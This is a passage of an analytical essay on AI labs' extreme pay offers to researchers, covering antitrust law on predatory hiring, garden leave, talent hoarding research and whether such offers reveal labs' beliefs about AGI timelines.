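The claim that any lab made an extreme offer to impress investors is mostly inference. Investors clearly pay for famous founders, and shareholders seem to dislike losing famous researchers, so an executive would have a reason to consider their opinion. But an executive who ignored investors completely might have made the same offers. Meta publicly disputed the largest reported figures, which fits this motive poorly, though it could have wanted investors to notice the names without noticing the cost.

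How much an employer should care about impressing investors also depends on when it needs their money. A start-up that must raise $2 billion this year can gain from a good impression even if the researcher disappoints in three years. An owner who plans to keep their shares for a decade and doesn't need to raise money in the meantime gains much less, because by then investors will have seen what the researcher produced.

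## How to tell which motive lay behind a hire

An employer can hire a researcher to get her work, keep her from a rival, unsettle her old team and please investors, all at once. Executives seldom explain how much each motive mattered, and a very large pay package is compatible with any of them. American courts have had to consider similar questions of motive in antitrust cases, because hiring a competitor's staff is normally legal, but a monopolist may break the law if it does so only to keep them from the competitor.

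The main test comes from *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges believed this was the first reported case in which anyone had claimed illegal monopolization through hiring.

### Five programmers and a memo

MacNeal-Schwendler (MSC) and Universal Analytics (UAI) both sold versions of NASTRAN, a program that originated at NASA and that the aerospace industry used. MSC had about 90 percent of the market, and UAI, its only significant competitor, had about 5 percent. Over fifteen months in 1986 and 1987, MSC hired five of UAI's six key technical employees. UAI could not replace them quickly because a new programmer needed two years of training. The judges assumed that the losses had made UAI less able to compete.

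UAI's main evidence was a memo in which MSC's executive vice president, Michael Gockel, recommended the third of these hires to the chief executive. The memo began with an instruction to keep it out of the personnel folder and throw it away. Gockel wrote that MSC had turned the man down some months earlier but that a previous recruit from UAI now strongly endorsed him, and added, "Also we wound UAI again".

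UAI's case never reached a jury because the judges held that no reasonable jury could have found for it, even on the most favourable reading of the facts. The programmers had approached MSC themselves, mostly through employment agencies, and all but one had been unhappy at UAI. MSC gave them raises of at most 20 percent, or $6,000. According to the earlier ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corp* (1989), MSC refused to tell one agency who its competitors were. MSC immediately put all five programmers to work on NASTRAN. It didn't require them to sign non-compete agreements, so any of them could have gone back to UAI.

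Another line of the memo hurt UAI's case, though the judges gave it little attention. Gockel mentioned that the programmer's future manager was tough enough to fire someone who didn't work out. A company hiring a man to keep him from UAI would hardly plan to fire him, since he could then return to UAI.

An AI lab that sued Meta over its 2025 recruiting would have better facts on two of these points, because Meta approached researchers itself and offered them far more than a 20 percent raise. The district court thought a claim of employee raiding needed, at a minimum, evidence that the new employer had actively tried to persuade people to move. But the lab would still have to show that Meta didn't really want the researchers' work.

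### Intent, non-use and pay

Predatory hiring is usually defined as acquiring talent to deny it to a competitor, not to use it. The definition comes from an antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, and the Ninth Circuit adopted it in UAI's case against MSC. A plaintiff can prove predatory hiring by showing that the company had this intent or that it clearly did not use the people it hired. In a footnote, the court added that UAI might also have won by showing that MSC intended to pay the programmers more than it could reasonably expect to get back from their work.

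The intent test usually fails when an employer has mixed motives. The judges accepted that MSC hired the programmers partly to hurt UAI, but they ruled for MSC because they thought its main reason was to get productive employees. Nearly all the defensive hiring that economists describe has mixed motives. In the earlier example, keeping a researcher away from Lab B accounts for two thirds of the most that Lab A would bid for her. Yet Lab A would put her to work on her first day, and its executives could truthfully testify that they wanted her to be productive.

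A court also needs only a yes or no answer, while someone trying to infer a company's beliefs from a $200 million package needs to know how much of the money each motive accounts for. Even a memo as frank as Gockel's would not show that unless it included figures.

The non-use test is easier to apply but finds only the crudest cases. Areeda and Turner conceded that a monopolist "would probably use important talent once acquired." They also advised courts not to judge whether the company used its recruits better than it could have used other available people. The test would therefore miss most talent hoarding as economists define it. In the model by Benkert and colleagues, even a hoarded team works on the buyer's products.

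The pay test, which compares a researcher's pay with the value of their work to the lab, fits extreme offers best. Lab A pays about $70 million for work worth $30 million to it, so it would fail the test however hard the researcher worked. Outsiders can seldom apply the test, because they know the pay but have to guess what the work is worth to the lab.

Suppose analysts can only estimate that a researcher's work is worth between $20 million and $300 million a year to Meta. Matt Deitke's $62.5 million a year falls well within that range, so they can't rule out that Meta was paying for his work alone. They could rule it out only if his pay exceeded the top of the range, which Meta's huge profits keep high. The test would work better on a company with modest revenue and slow growth, but such companies don't make these offers.

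Even proof that an employer paid more than a person's work was worth would not show that it wanted to harm anyone. It may have been trying to impress investors, or it may have overestimated the work's value, which is a common mistake in auctions. Suppose a researcher's work would really be worth $60 million to each of five labs, but they estimate it at $40, $50, $60, $70 and $80 million. If each bids up to its own estimate, the most optimistic lab hires her for about $70 million. It overpays by $10 million even though no lab was trying to harm a rival. Careful bidders allow for this by bidding below their estimates. The footnote's test deals with the problem by depending on whether the employer *intended* to pay more than it could reasonably expect the work to be worth, but intent is hard to prove.

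### People paid not to work

The clearest cases of AI companies paying researchers without using their work involve people who have already resigned. Under *garden leave*, a company keeps paying someone who has left her job, and she may not work for a competitor until the period ends. The State of AI, a website on the industry, reports that Google DeepMind's researchers in Britain have clauses lasting six months to a year. A former employee told Business Insider that no other company wants to sign someone who can't start for a year, which is "forever in AI." Nando de Freitas, a former director at DeepMind, publicly urged people not to sign such contracts.

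An employer gets no work from a researcher on garden leave, so the salary it pays gives some idea of how much it values delaying her move to a rival. If DeepMind could release a researcher early but pays her $2 million to stay out for a year, it presumably thinks the delay is worth at least $2 million. The delay could be worth far more, since the company would pay the same salary if it were worth $50 million. The $2 million is also small compared with an extreme offer.

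A company may have an innocent reason for making departing researchers wait before they join a rival, which is to protect its secrets. A researcher who resigns in the middle of a training run knows how the model is being trained, but much of that knowledge will be out of date after a year. A company can want to protect it without caring who gets her talent afterwards. If she had spent her last year on unrelated work, she would have few fresh secrets, so a company that still insisted on the full twelve months would more likely be trying to keep her skills from a rival. The variation in clauses between six months and a year doesn't help much in telling the two motives apart, because senior people usually know more secrets and are also more useful to competitors.

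Areeda and Turner compared hiring people without intending to use them with paying an outsider for a promise not to compete. They thought a court could identify the promise much more easily, because it either exists or doesn't. Garden leave is nearly the same kind of promise, in writing. But it usually follows years of real work, so it is better evidence of why a company delays people's departure than of why it hired them.

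Garden leave is also of little use in explaining Meta's offers. According to The State of AI, it works only where the law enforces non-compete agreements, and California, where Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce them.

Accounts of people left idle from the start are closer to what the judges had in mind. After Meta laid off thousands of employees in late 2022, one of them, Brit Levy, complained in a widely shared video that staff had to fight to find work. Levy thought Meta had hired people so that other companies couldn't have them, and compared this to hoarding Pokémon cards. Madelyn Machado, a former recruiter at Meta, described being paid $190,000 a year to do almost nothing. Truth on the Market quotes the Pokémon comparison in a discussion of AI scientists on garden leave, but neither Levy nor Machado was an AI researcher.

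Poor planning would produce the same complaints. Meta hired very quickly during the pandemic because it expected the boom in online activity to last, and Mark Zuckerberg later admitted he had been wrong. New employees may well have arrived before their managers had work for them, and junior staff are unlikely to know why executives approved their jobs. The layoffs also count against hoarding, since people who have lost their jobs can go straight to a competitor.

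A third possibility is conflict inside the company. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) discusses research by Ingrid Haegele on managers who discourage good employees from applying for jobs in other departments. A talented person may therefore do little useful work because her own manager keeps her from moving to another department, even if the company's leaders weren't thinking about competitors.

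### Higher pay and fewer patents

Economists have looked for idle hiring in employment records, because individual stories can't show how common it is. Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag start from a model in which an established company hires an inventor so that it can shelve her idea. The Becker Friedman Institute summarised their work in 2023.

Suppose a company earns $100 million from its product. An improved version would earn its seller $130 million but cost $50 million to develop. A new firm would gain $80 million by developing it, because it has no existing sales to lose. The established company would spend $50 million to earn an extra $30 million, so it would rather not develop the improved version. But if the new firm does, the established company loses its whole $100 million. It is therefore willing to pay up to $100 million to hire the inventor, so it outbids the new firm and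 leaves her idea undeveloped.

If development cost only $20 million, the established company would make the improvement itself. In the model, it shelves an idea only when developing it costs more than the extra revenue it would bring in. The company would also develop an idea that cost the same $50 million but doubled its revenue. So people with modest ideas that are expensive to carry out are most at risk of being hired and ignored.

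Akcigit and Goldschlag then followed more than 760,000 American inventors through quarterly employment records. They counted a company as an incumbent if it was more than 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees, and as young if it was no more than five years old. They compared how inventors' pay and patents changed after each kind of company hired them. Inventors hired by incumbents earned 12.6 percent more and produced 6 to 11 percent less, as noted earlier, so incumbents paid roughly 20 to 27 percent more per unit of measured output. The share of inventors working for incumbents rose from 48 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016.

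The results fit the model, but they also fit more innocent explanations. Inventors choose their employers, and someone who wants a steady, well-paid job may also plan to take fewer risks. Choo points out that the comparison can't show what the same inventor would have produced elsewhere, and that a young firm may lack the equipment or colleagues to carry out her idea. Large companies can also afford to pay more for the same person.

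Patent counts may miss much of researchers' work. In the census data that Akcigit and colleagues assembled on AI researchers, those who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year. They also obtained more than six times as many patents as before, relative to researchers who changed jobs within academia, so counting only papers could wrongly suggest that companies were leaving them idle. A researcher at a frontier lab may produce neither papers nor patents, because the lab keeps her methods secret and her work goes into the next model.

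### Keeping people after patents weaken

Wu and Qian tried to test for the strategic motive more directly in *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, the working paper on idle AI researchers mentioned earlier. They used a Supreme Court decision that made software harder to patent, because it affected some companies' reasons to hold on to staff and not others'. A company that can no longer rely on a patent to stop competitors copying its methods has more reason to keep the people who know them.

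According to Choo, the affected companies' monthly net hiring then rose by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. If that lasted a year, a company with 1,000 skilled employees would have nearly 40 more than it otherwise would. Wu and Qian take this as evidence of hoarding. They recommend limits on garden leave, narrower non-compete agreements for researchers who have had public funding, and pressure on companies to put their best researchers to work.

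The blog Truth on the Market objected to this inference, arguing that the idle staff, the competitors' losses and the missed inventions all come from the model's assumptions, not from the data. The blog's publisher, the International Center for Law and Economics, is a think tank that is generally sceptical of antitrust enforcement. The blog also quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who observed in 1972 that economists tend to look for a monopoly explanation when they don't understand a business practice.

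The objection seems right. When patents protect less, secrecy matters more, so a company may try harder to keep its researchers even while they are fully occupied. The ruling may also have changed which of the company's own projects were worth pursuing, as Choo notes. In either case, departures would fall even if no researchers were idle. But the objection doesn't show that the researchers were busy either, because the data on hiring and departures don't record what they did at work.

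Choo suggests a better comparison, between companies that face the same rise in outside demand for their researchers but differ in how well they can support research. If those with few suitable projects keep just as many researchers without starting new projects, hoarding looks likely. If they give the researchers they keep more research to do, hoarding looks less likely. Patent records would not be enough, so an economist would need project budgets and assignments from inside the companies.

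At AI labs, computing power would be the obvious thing to measure, because researchers can't run experiments without chips. If a lab raised pay to keep 50 researchers but gave them only a tenth of the computing power that similar colleagues got, it would struggle to explain the raises by the value of their work. This could still be prudent for a while. Choo observes that a company may keep a specialist while it waits for equipment or for a technical problem to be solved, and a lab whose new data centre opens in six months might reasonably hire its researchers now.

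### Scrutiny of acquihires

American regulators have become more interested in deals that move whole teams. In a *reverse acquihire*, a company hires a start-up's founders and main researchers and licenses its technology, but the start-up continues to exist. Microsoft did this with Inflection, and Google with Character.AI and Windsurf. Pittock reports in ProMarket, a competition-policy site, that Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal called such deals "de facto" mergers. The Justice Department's top antitrust official called them a "red flag" when companies seem to have designed them to avoid merger review.

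The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has announced that it will scrutinise acquihires. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned about companies that "buy and kill but for the skill", as quoted in a note by the consultancy Analysis Group on its 2025 article *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*. In February, senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department, which share antitrust enforcement, asking for more scrutiny. *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) reports that the letter prompted antitrust lawyers to hold a public discussion in May about whether the law has a gap at all. Most of the visible activity so far has been speeches, letters and announcements.

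Regulators reviewing a merger can ask how a team's move affects competition without having to settle why the company wanted the team. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took this approach to Microsoft and Inflection. It decided that the deal counted as a merger because Microsoft had obtained most of Inflection's team, its know-how and a licence together, which was more than it could have got by ordinary hiring. It then cleared the deal because it found that Inflection was not an important competitor.

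Pittock thinks the law is too relaxed about hiring because it treats employees as one input among many. At a frontier AI start-up, Pittock argues, the team is the competitor, so a company that hires all of it has bought out a rival, even if it gives everyone work and some of them later leave. That seems plausible for a small start-up. The argument is less convincing when Pittock describes computing power as a commodity that anyone can buy from a cloud provider, because staff account for only a small share of Anthropic's expenses, and a team that leaves without access to a great deal of computing power isn't yet a competitor.

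More regulatory scrutiny could help reveal motive, mainly by producing documents. American merger filings must include papers that executives prepared to assess a deal's effects on competition, and regulators can demand more. Those papers might include the company's own estimate of what a team's work was worth, which outsiders need to apply the pay test but don't have.

### Signs an outsider can look for

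Without such documents, an outsider has to compare how companies treat different people. The motives lead to somewhat different predictions.

| Motive | Who gets the largest offers | What recruits do | How long the company tries to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output value | People whose work is worth most to it, whoever else wants them | Get computing power and colleagues quickly | As long as they are productive |
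| Denial value | People whom a direct competitor wants or already has | Usually work, but perhaps on minor projects | As long as the competitor could use them, even after they stop working |
| Disruption value | Several people on an important team, often with short deadlines | Hardly matters | Hardly matters once the rival's team has suffered |
| Investor value | Famous people, especially before the company raises money | Take visible jobs | At least until investors have paid |

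One check is to compare a lab's offers to equally able people with and without rival bidders. A gap in pay doesn't by itself show a defensive motive, because every employer pays less when it can. A lab that wanted only good work might still pay $50 million to a researcher with another offer and $5 million to an equally able one without, but it should be keen to hire the second because she costs less. A lab that pursued only its competitors' staff and ignored equally good people at universities would seem more interested in keeping researchers from competitors, or perhaps in the competitors' training recipes.

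A more revealing test would compare two people with equally large offers from different kinds of employer. Suppose two of Lab A's researchers each add $30 million to its profit and each has a $50 million offer, one from Lab B and the other from a hedge fund that doesn't compete with A. If A cares only about the work they do for it, it should let both go. If A would lose $60 million when one of them joined B, it should match B's offer but not the hedge fund's. Competition for staff can't explain that difference, since both researchers had the same outside offer. The comparison would therefore show whether A was paying to keep a researcher away from B. It would not show whether A was trying to deny B the researcher's talent or to protect its own secrets, because part of the $60 million might be the harm from B learning A's methods.

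Outsiders can now see more easily whether recruits get real work, because some labs list contributors in their technical reports, as DeepSeek did for V4. If a $100 million recruit appears on no model, paper or product for two years, there is some reason to suspect that the hire was defensive. A few months without results means very little, and contributor lists don't show whether someone led the work or played a minor part.

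How long a company binds people is evidence of its motive mainly when the restriction outlasts the job. Stock that vests over four years gives a researcher a reason to stay, but an employer who only wanted her work would offer that too. Garden leave and non-compete agreements continue after the work stops, so they must protect the company from competitors in some way. A company that hired people only to keep them from a competitor might drop them once the competitor had filled the job or lost interest. Benkert and colleagues predict more job volatility for people who arrive through acquihires, though disappointing performance would lead to the same departures.

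By this last sign, Meta doesn't seem to have had much success in keeping its most expensive hires from competitors, since Pang and, reportedly, Tulloch left for competitors within about a year. Meta may still have hired them partly for that reason. The amount of stock each gave up by leaving isn't public, but it would be better evidence of how hard Meta tried to keep them than the headline value of their packages.

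## How strategic motives weaken the argument from pay to AGI beliefs

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company made an extreme offer, but several commentators have attributed the size of the offers to the pursuit of AGI. In Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan explains the hiring frenzy by saying that the first company to build AGI could become the most valuable in history, so companies must "pay whatever it takes to get the best talent possible." Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg’s $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off* (2025) says that anyone who wonders why Meta needs superhuman AI when it already makes a fortune from advertising is "underestimating the hottest prize in tech."

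Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the bidding war as the public side of a secret race. It says the companies in the race are all betting on trillions of dollars in productivity gains, and that for them "the timeline is the biggest question." PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker* reports a similar argument, that the salaries reflect the stakes of being first to AGI or superintelligence.

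People were inferring AI companies' beliefs about AGI from their budgets well before 2025. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) pointed out that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and treated the spending choices of labs and governments as "significant evidence" of what they knew about AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) inferred from Alphabet's restraint in hiring that its managers doubted AGI would arrive by 2043. By the same reasoning, lavish spending ought to show confidence that it will.

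### What the argument has to assume

To get from an extreme offer to a lab's beliefs about AGI, one needs four premises:

1. The reported offer is what the lab is willing to pay.
2. A lab pays no more than it expects the person's work to be worth.
3. The work could be worth that much only if AGI is near or the winner takes all.
4. The belief is the lab's, and not just one executive's or its investors'.

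A reported offer can overstate what a company expects to pay. The $1.5 billion offer that Andrew Tulloch refused was a maximum that depended partly on Meta's share price, according to TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*. Suppose a package reported at $300 million guarantees $100 million and pays the rest only if the share price doubles. If the company thinks there is a one-in-four chance of that, it expects to pay $150 million, half the reported amount.

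The disruption motive breaks this premise most directly, because a lab that expects a researcher to say no may offer more than it wants to pay. Siegler observed in *Can Meta Buy the Future of AI?* that nobody had yet accepted the largest packages, and that the people who had moved from OpenAI to Meta reportedly got smaller ones. But Matt Deitke's acceptance shows that Meta did sometimes have to pay.

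The reported figure can also understate what the lab was willing to pay, because a winning bidder may have been prepared to go well above the runner-up's limit. So if this premise fails and the others hold, the argument still works with a different number. For example, a package reported as $300 million that really costs $100 million still needs an explanation.

Denial, disruption and investor value all contradict the premise that a lab pays only for work. In the same essay, Krishnan mentions denial, remarking that an engineer who works for one company isn't working for another. 宁 compares extreme pay to an insurance premium. Part of it covers failed training runs, which good work prevents, and the rest covers the loss if a rival hires the person.

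If only this premise fails, the offer still shows that the lab expected some benefit worth the price. Someone who thinks the offers reflect a belief in AGI could reply that only AGI would make it worth that much to keep a researcher from a rival. They would then be arguing from what the lab would lose if a rival hired the researcher, rather than from the value of the researcher's work.

Pay this high could be justified without AGI or a winner-take-all market, even if labs have no strategic motives. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Anthropic's Ben Mann put even odds on superintelligence arriving by about 2028. Yet when the interviewer asked about the $100 million offers, Mann justified them by the value of making Anthropic's models 1 or 5 percent cheaper to run.

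By Epoch AI's estimate, one percent of what Anthropic spent on running models for customers in 2025 was about $27 million. A four-year, $100 million package costs $25 million a year, so a researcher who cut the cost of running those models by one percent would save slightly more than their pay. A lab could therefore justify such an offer without any belief about AGI.

The Axios article that describes the secret race also reports that investors had recently become confident of AI companies' ordinary sales. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue could reach $174 billion in 2030. Sales on that scale, together with the superstar effect, could support very high pay. A large budget for something other than salaries could also support it. In *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, Andrew Ng compares AI companies with Netflix, which can afford to pay above the market rate because its salaries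 are small relative to its $18 billion content budget. Employers that don't expect to automate the economy also make very large offers. The Los Angeles Dodgers, a baseball team, agreed to pay Shohei Ohtani $700 million over ten years, which is more per year than Deitke's package.

Even when an offer does depend on the possibility of AGI, the company may not expect AGI. *Meta's AI Relativity Theory* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years. He added, "I believe there's a shot at that." He was describing how to act under uncertainty. Suppose a researcher's work would be worth $2 billion to Meta if superintelligence arrived within three years and $40 million if it didn't. At a 10 percent chance of superintelligence, her work has an expected value of $236 million. Meta could then pay her $200 million while thinking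 that superintelligence probably won't arrive within three years.

The premise also combines the belief that AGI will arrive soon with the belief that there will be a single winner, but a company could hold one without the other. It might expect one chatbot to dominate the way Google came to dominate web search, and still think AGI is many decades away. Even if an offer proved that the company held at least one of these beliefs, it would not show which one.

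If only this premise fails, the lab still expects the researcher's work to be worth the pay. The offer then shows great confidence in the AI business and in the researcher, which may be all that most of these offers show.

The last premise fails when a lab hires to satisfy investors, since it can respond to their belief in AGI without sharing it. Who controls the company also affects whose belief an offer reflects. Siegler points out that Meta has "founder control", which the other big public companies bidding for researchers lack, and wonders whether those companies' compensation committees would approve such sums. Zuckerberg can make an extreme offer even if he alone is convinced. A similar offer from Google would probably need more people's agreement, so it would be better evidence of what the company's leaders believe as a group.

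A lab may have no single view about AGI for a pay offer to reveal. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines.

Executives' statements don't settle whether extreme pay reflects a belief in AGI. According to PYMNTS, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was spending on recruits because of its "conviction" that superintelligence would improve everything the company does, but he has reason to excite investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. This can't be true of every forecast. The paper cites DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028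 back in 2011, when nobody was offering researchers $100 million.

If the first three premises held and only this one failed, someone with a lot of money would still believe in AGI or a single winner, but that person might not work on the models.

### How much one offer should change an estimate

A premise can also be partly true. If a lab pays mainly for a researcher's work and a little to hurt her old employer, the offer is still some evidence of what the lab believes. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. At a ratio of 1, the observation is equally likely either way and the estimate shouldn't change.

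Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 labs have short timelines, so the prior probability that any given lab has them is 30 percent. Assume first that labs pay only for output. A lab with short timelines then has a 0.6 probability of making an extreme offer, and a lab without them has a 0.1 probability, because a few researchers are worth that much to existing products. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

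Of the 30 labs with short timelines, 18 make an offer, as do 7 of the other 70. So 18 of the 25 labs that make an offer, or 72 percent, have short timelines. Odds give the same result. The prior odds of short timelines are 3 to 7, and labs with short timelines are 6 times as likely to make an offer, so the odds given an offer are 18 to 7.

Suppose 30 of 100 labs have short timelines, and strategic motives raise the probability of an extreme offer to 0.7 for those labs and 0.4 for the rest. Then 21 labs with short timelines and 28 without make such offers, so an offer raises the chance that a lab has short timelines only from 30 to 43 percent.

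| What moves the labs | Offers from the 30 labs with short timelines | Offers from the other 70 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a lab making an offer has short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 18 | 7 | 6 | 72% |
| Output, plus strategic motives in labs of both kinds | 21 | 28 | 1.75 | 43% |
| Output, plus strategic motives only in labs with short timelines | 27 | 7 | 9 | 79% |

Nearly all of the change from 72 to 43 percent comes from the 21 extra labs that make offers despite not having short timelines. The table's last row leaves them out. If only labs that expected AGI soon cared about disrupting rivals or denying them researchers, strategic motives would make an extreme offer *better* evidence of short timelines than it was when labs paid only for output. A strategic motive therefore weakens the inference only to the extent that a lab without short timelines would have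 acted on it too.

Some labs would surely make extreme pay offers even without the beliefs about AGI that such offers are taken to show. Axios reports that after Zuckerberg realised in 2012 that Facebook was behind on the mobile web, it bought Instagram for $1 billion and later WhatsApp for $16 billion. Those deals brought users as well as staff, so they aren't a close match for hiring one researcher, but they show that Zuckerberg will pay a great deal to catch up in a market where AGI isn't at stake. A lab can also make such offers to impress investors, whatever its own view of AGI.

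The value of disrupting a rival probably depends more on timelines. Slowing a rival by a month is worth more to a lab that thinks the race will end in three years than to one that expects to compete for thirty. The correct figure may therefore lie between those in the last two rows of the table. If strategic motives brought the number of offers to 24 from labs with short timelines and 21 from the others, the chance would be 53 percent.

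Labs that expect AGI soon may also be less likely to make extreme offers than these numbers assume. According to 宁, an Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's pay, though Siegler suspected at the time that Anthropic was matching some offers. Mann said that colleagues turned Meta down because the best they could hope for there was to make money, while at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity. A lab can pay its staff less if they think their work is that important. If this lowered the probability of an offer from labs with short timelines to 0.5 and left the other labs at 0.4, the ratio would be 1.25, and an offer would raise the chance that a lab has short timelines to only 35 percent.

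In the same example, 12 labs with short timelines and 63 others make no offer when labs pay only for output, so a lab that makes no offer has a 16 percent chance of having short timelines. If strategic motives raise the chance of an offer to 0.7 for labs with short timelines and 0.4 for the others, the figure is 18 percent. Strategic motives can thus greatly weaken the inference from an extreme offer but barely affect the inference from the absence of one, because a lab that makes no offer has passed up the strategic benefits as well.

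This would support the 2023 paper's reading of Alphabet, or a similar reading of Apple, which let Ruoming Pang go, only if labs with short timelines nearly always join the bidding. If only half of them do, and other labs still join 40 percent of the time, restraint lowers the chance that a lab has short timelines from 30 percent to just 26 percent.

### Counting offers

Meta made many extreme offers, and other labs raised their pay too. These offers are not independent evidence, so their ratios should not simply be multiplied together. Multiplying the ratios for ten offers, at 1.75 each, would give a combined ratio of about 270 and raise a 30 percent estimate to 99 percent, even though each offer is only weak evidence.

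Multiplying the evidence from each offer is valid only if someone who already knew whether the lab had short timelines would not expect another offer more after seeing the first. Ten offers from Meta don't meet this condition. Zuckerberg said that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get its "50 or 70" top researchers. Once he had decided to hire that many people from competitors, more large offers were bound to follow, whether his reason was AGI, advertising or fear of Google. The tenth offer therefore adds almost no evidence about his timelines beyond the first.

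Labs also match one another's pay, so their offers are connected. OpenAI reviewed its pay after losing people to Meta. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's rivals then hired key employees from Meta and from each other, which drove pay up further. Siegler asked whether "one desperate actor resetting the market" would be enough to make the others follow.

Suppose that once Meta has made an offer, a rival will match it with probability 0.9 if it has short timelines and 0.8 if it doesn't, since losing its best people would hurt it either way. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so a match should raise a 30 percent estimate that the rival has short timelines to about 33 percent. The offer that starts a bidding war can be decent evidence about the lab that made it, but the raises that follow mostly show that other labs want to keep their staff.

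Treating a winning bid and the bid it beat as separate evidence also risks counting the same valuation twice. If OpenAI would pay up to $195 million to keep a researcher and Meta hires her for $200 million, both figures mostly reflect OpenAI's limit, because Meta only had to outbid OpenAI. They are not independent judgments of her worth. If OpenAI set that limit high because it feared what Meta would do with her, neither figure is much evidence of what the labs believe about AGI.

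Some offers may be almost no evidence of a lab's beliefs about AGI, because the lab expected them to be refused. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $200 million for work it values at $100 million, and expects a refused offer to bring it $20 million in benefits from publicity and disruption to a rival. The lab loses $100 million if she accepts and gains $20 million if she refuses, so the offer makes sense if it thinks her chance of accepting is less than one in six. It could make the same offer to ten such researchers, for a total of $2 billion, while valuing their work at only $1 billion. Since Deitke accepted his offer from Meta, this explanation is more plausible for a few of the largest offers than for Meta's whole campaign.

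News coverage also makes huge offers seem more common than they are. Many of the articles about $100 million bonuses are based on one podcast appearance by Sam Altman, and reporters are more likely to hear about and report a huge offer than a moderate one.

A related mistake is to infer when AGI will arrive from what labs believe. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game." That seems reasonable for one company's bet, but it is less clear how much more evidence five companies' bets provide. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, in which companies invest in one another, rely on the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to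 Meta takes her opinions about AGI with her. If five labs have short timelines because they have employed many of the same people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be.

### What would make pay good evidence again

An extreme offer would be much better evidence if no rival wanted the researcher. Labs normally pay less when they have no competition, so suppose she is rich, has retired, and will return to work only for $100 million. No other lab is interested, and the lab that hires her keeps the deal secret. The lab then can't be paying to keep her from a rival, disrupt another team, or impress investors. In the illustration, the ratio would go back to 6.

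A researcher might be worth $100 million to a company with large sales and no interest in AGI. An offer of that size would be stronger evidence of AGI beliefs if it came from a small lab. At a lab with $500 million in annual revenue, a researcher who raised sales by 1 percent would bring in $5 million a year. To pay her $100 million out of its own money, the lab would have to expect her to raise sales by far more than 1 percent, or expect its business to become far larger. The same offer funded by venture capitalists would be weaker evidence, since it might reflect their hopes more than the lab's.

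High pay that survived a shortage of money would also be informative about labs' beliefs. 宁 argues that how long companies can sustain extreme pay depends on their cash flow and ability to borrow. Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed its operating cash flow, and American technology companies have issued about 70 percent more debt than a year earlier. 宁 expects pay to adjust faster if, in the same quarter, capital spending stops growing, free cash flow stays negative, technology companies sell fewer bonds and lenders charge them higher interest.

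If funding became scarce and extreme offers disappeared, it would suggest that companies had been making them largely because they could afford to. Short timelines could still have played a part, since a lab that has run out of money can't act on its beliefs. If a lab cut other spending to keep making the offers, its wealth would be a less convincing explanation for them. The lab might still be afraid of a rival, so it would be more informative if it made these sacrifices for researchers no one else was trying to hire.

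The timing of the work a lab pays for could also indicate when the lab expects AGI. A lab that expected AGI in three years should pay a lot for work that will be finished in two and very little for a research programme that needs ten. Mann recalled a new employee asking why Anthropic had hired them if AI was going to replace everyone. He answered that the next couple of years were critical.

A lab's preference for quick results isn't enough on its own to show that it expects AGI soon, because a lab buying a rival's training methods also wants them before they go out of date. The evidence would be stronger if the lab paid the same premium for immediate work by university researchers, who don't know any rival's methods, while closing projects it expected to be profitable in the 2030s. A lab that planned to compete for decades would have little reason to give up those profits.

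A lab with very short timelines would probably also try hard to keep its researchers until AGI arrived. 宁 cites figures from People in AI, which tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists over twelve months and lost 785. The profiles are self-reported, and the count covers far more researchers than the few who got extreme offers, so Meta may have fought hard for those few and let many of the others go. Meta's renewal offers to its most expensive recruits, especially to any whom no competitor was trying to hire, would be better evidence of its timelines than their original packages.

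## Whether paying to deny a rival itself shows belief in a winner-take-all prize

Suppose Meta did pay a researcher $100 million mainly to keep her away from OpenAI. Someone could still reasonably argue that the offer shows a belief in AGI. Companies don't pay that much to keep one person from a competitor unless the competitor's success would hurt them terribly, most obviously because it would build AGI first and take the whole market. On this view, the offer reveals the same belief whether Meta wanted her work for itself or feared what she would build for OpenAI.

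The reply is right that a lab paying to keep a researcher from a rival must expect to lose something otherwise. How large that loss must be to justify the pay depends on how much difference one researcher makes.

### The loss that a denial payment implies

A researcher's denial value is the amount by which she would raise the rival's chance of success (Δ*p*), multiplied by the loss that success would cause (*L*):

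denial value = Δ*p* × *L*

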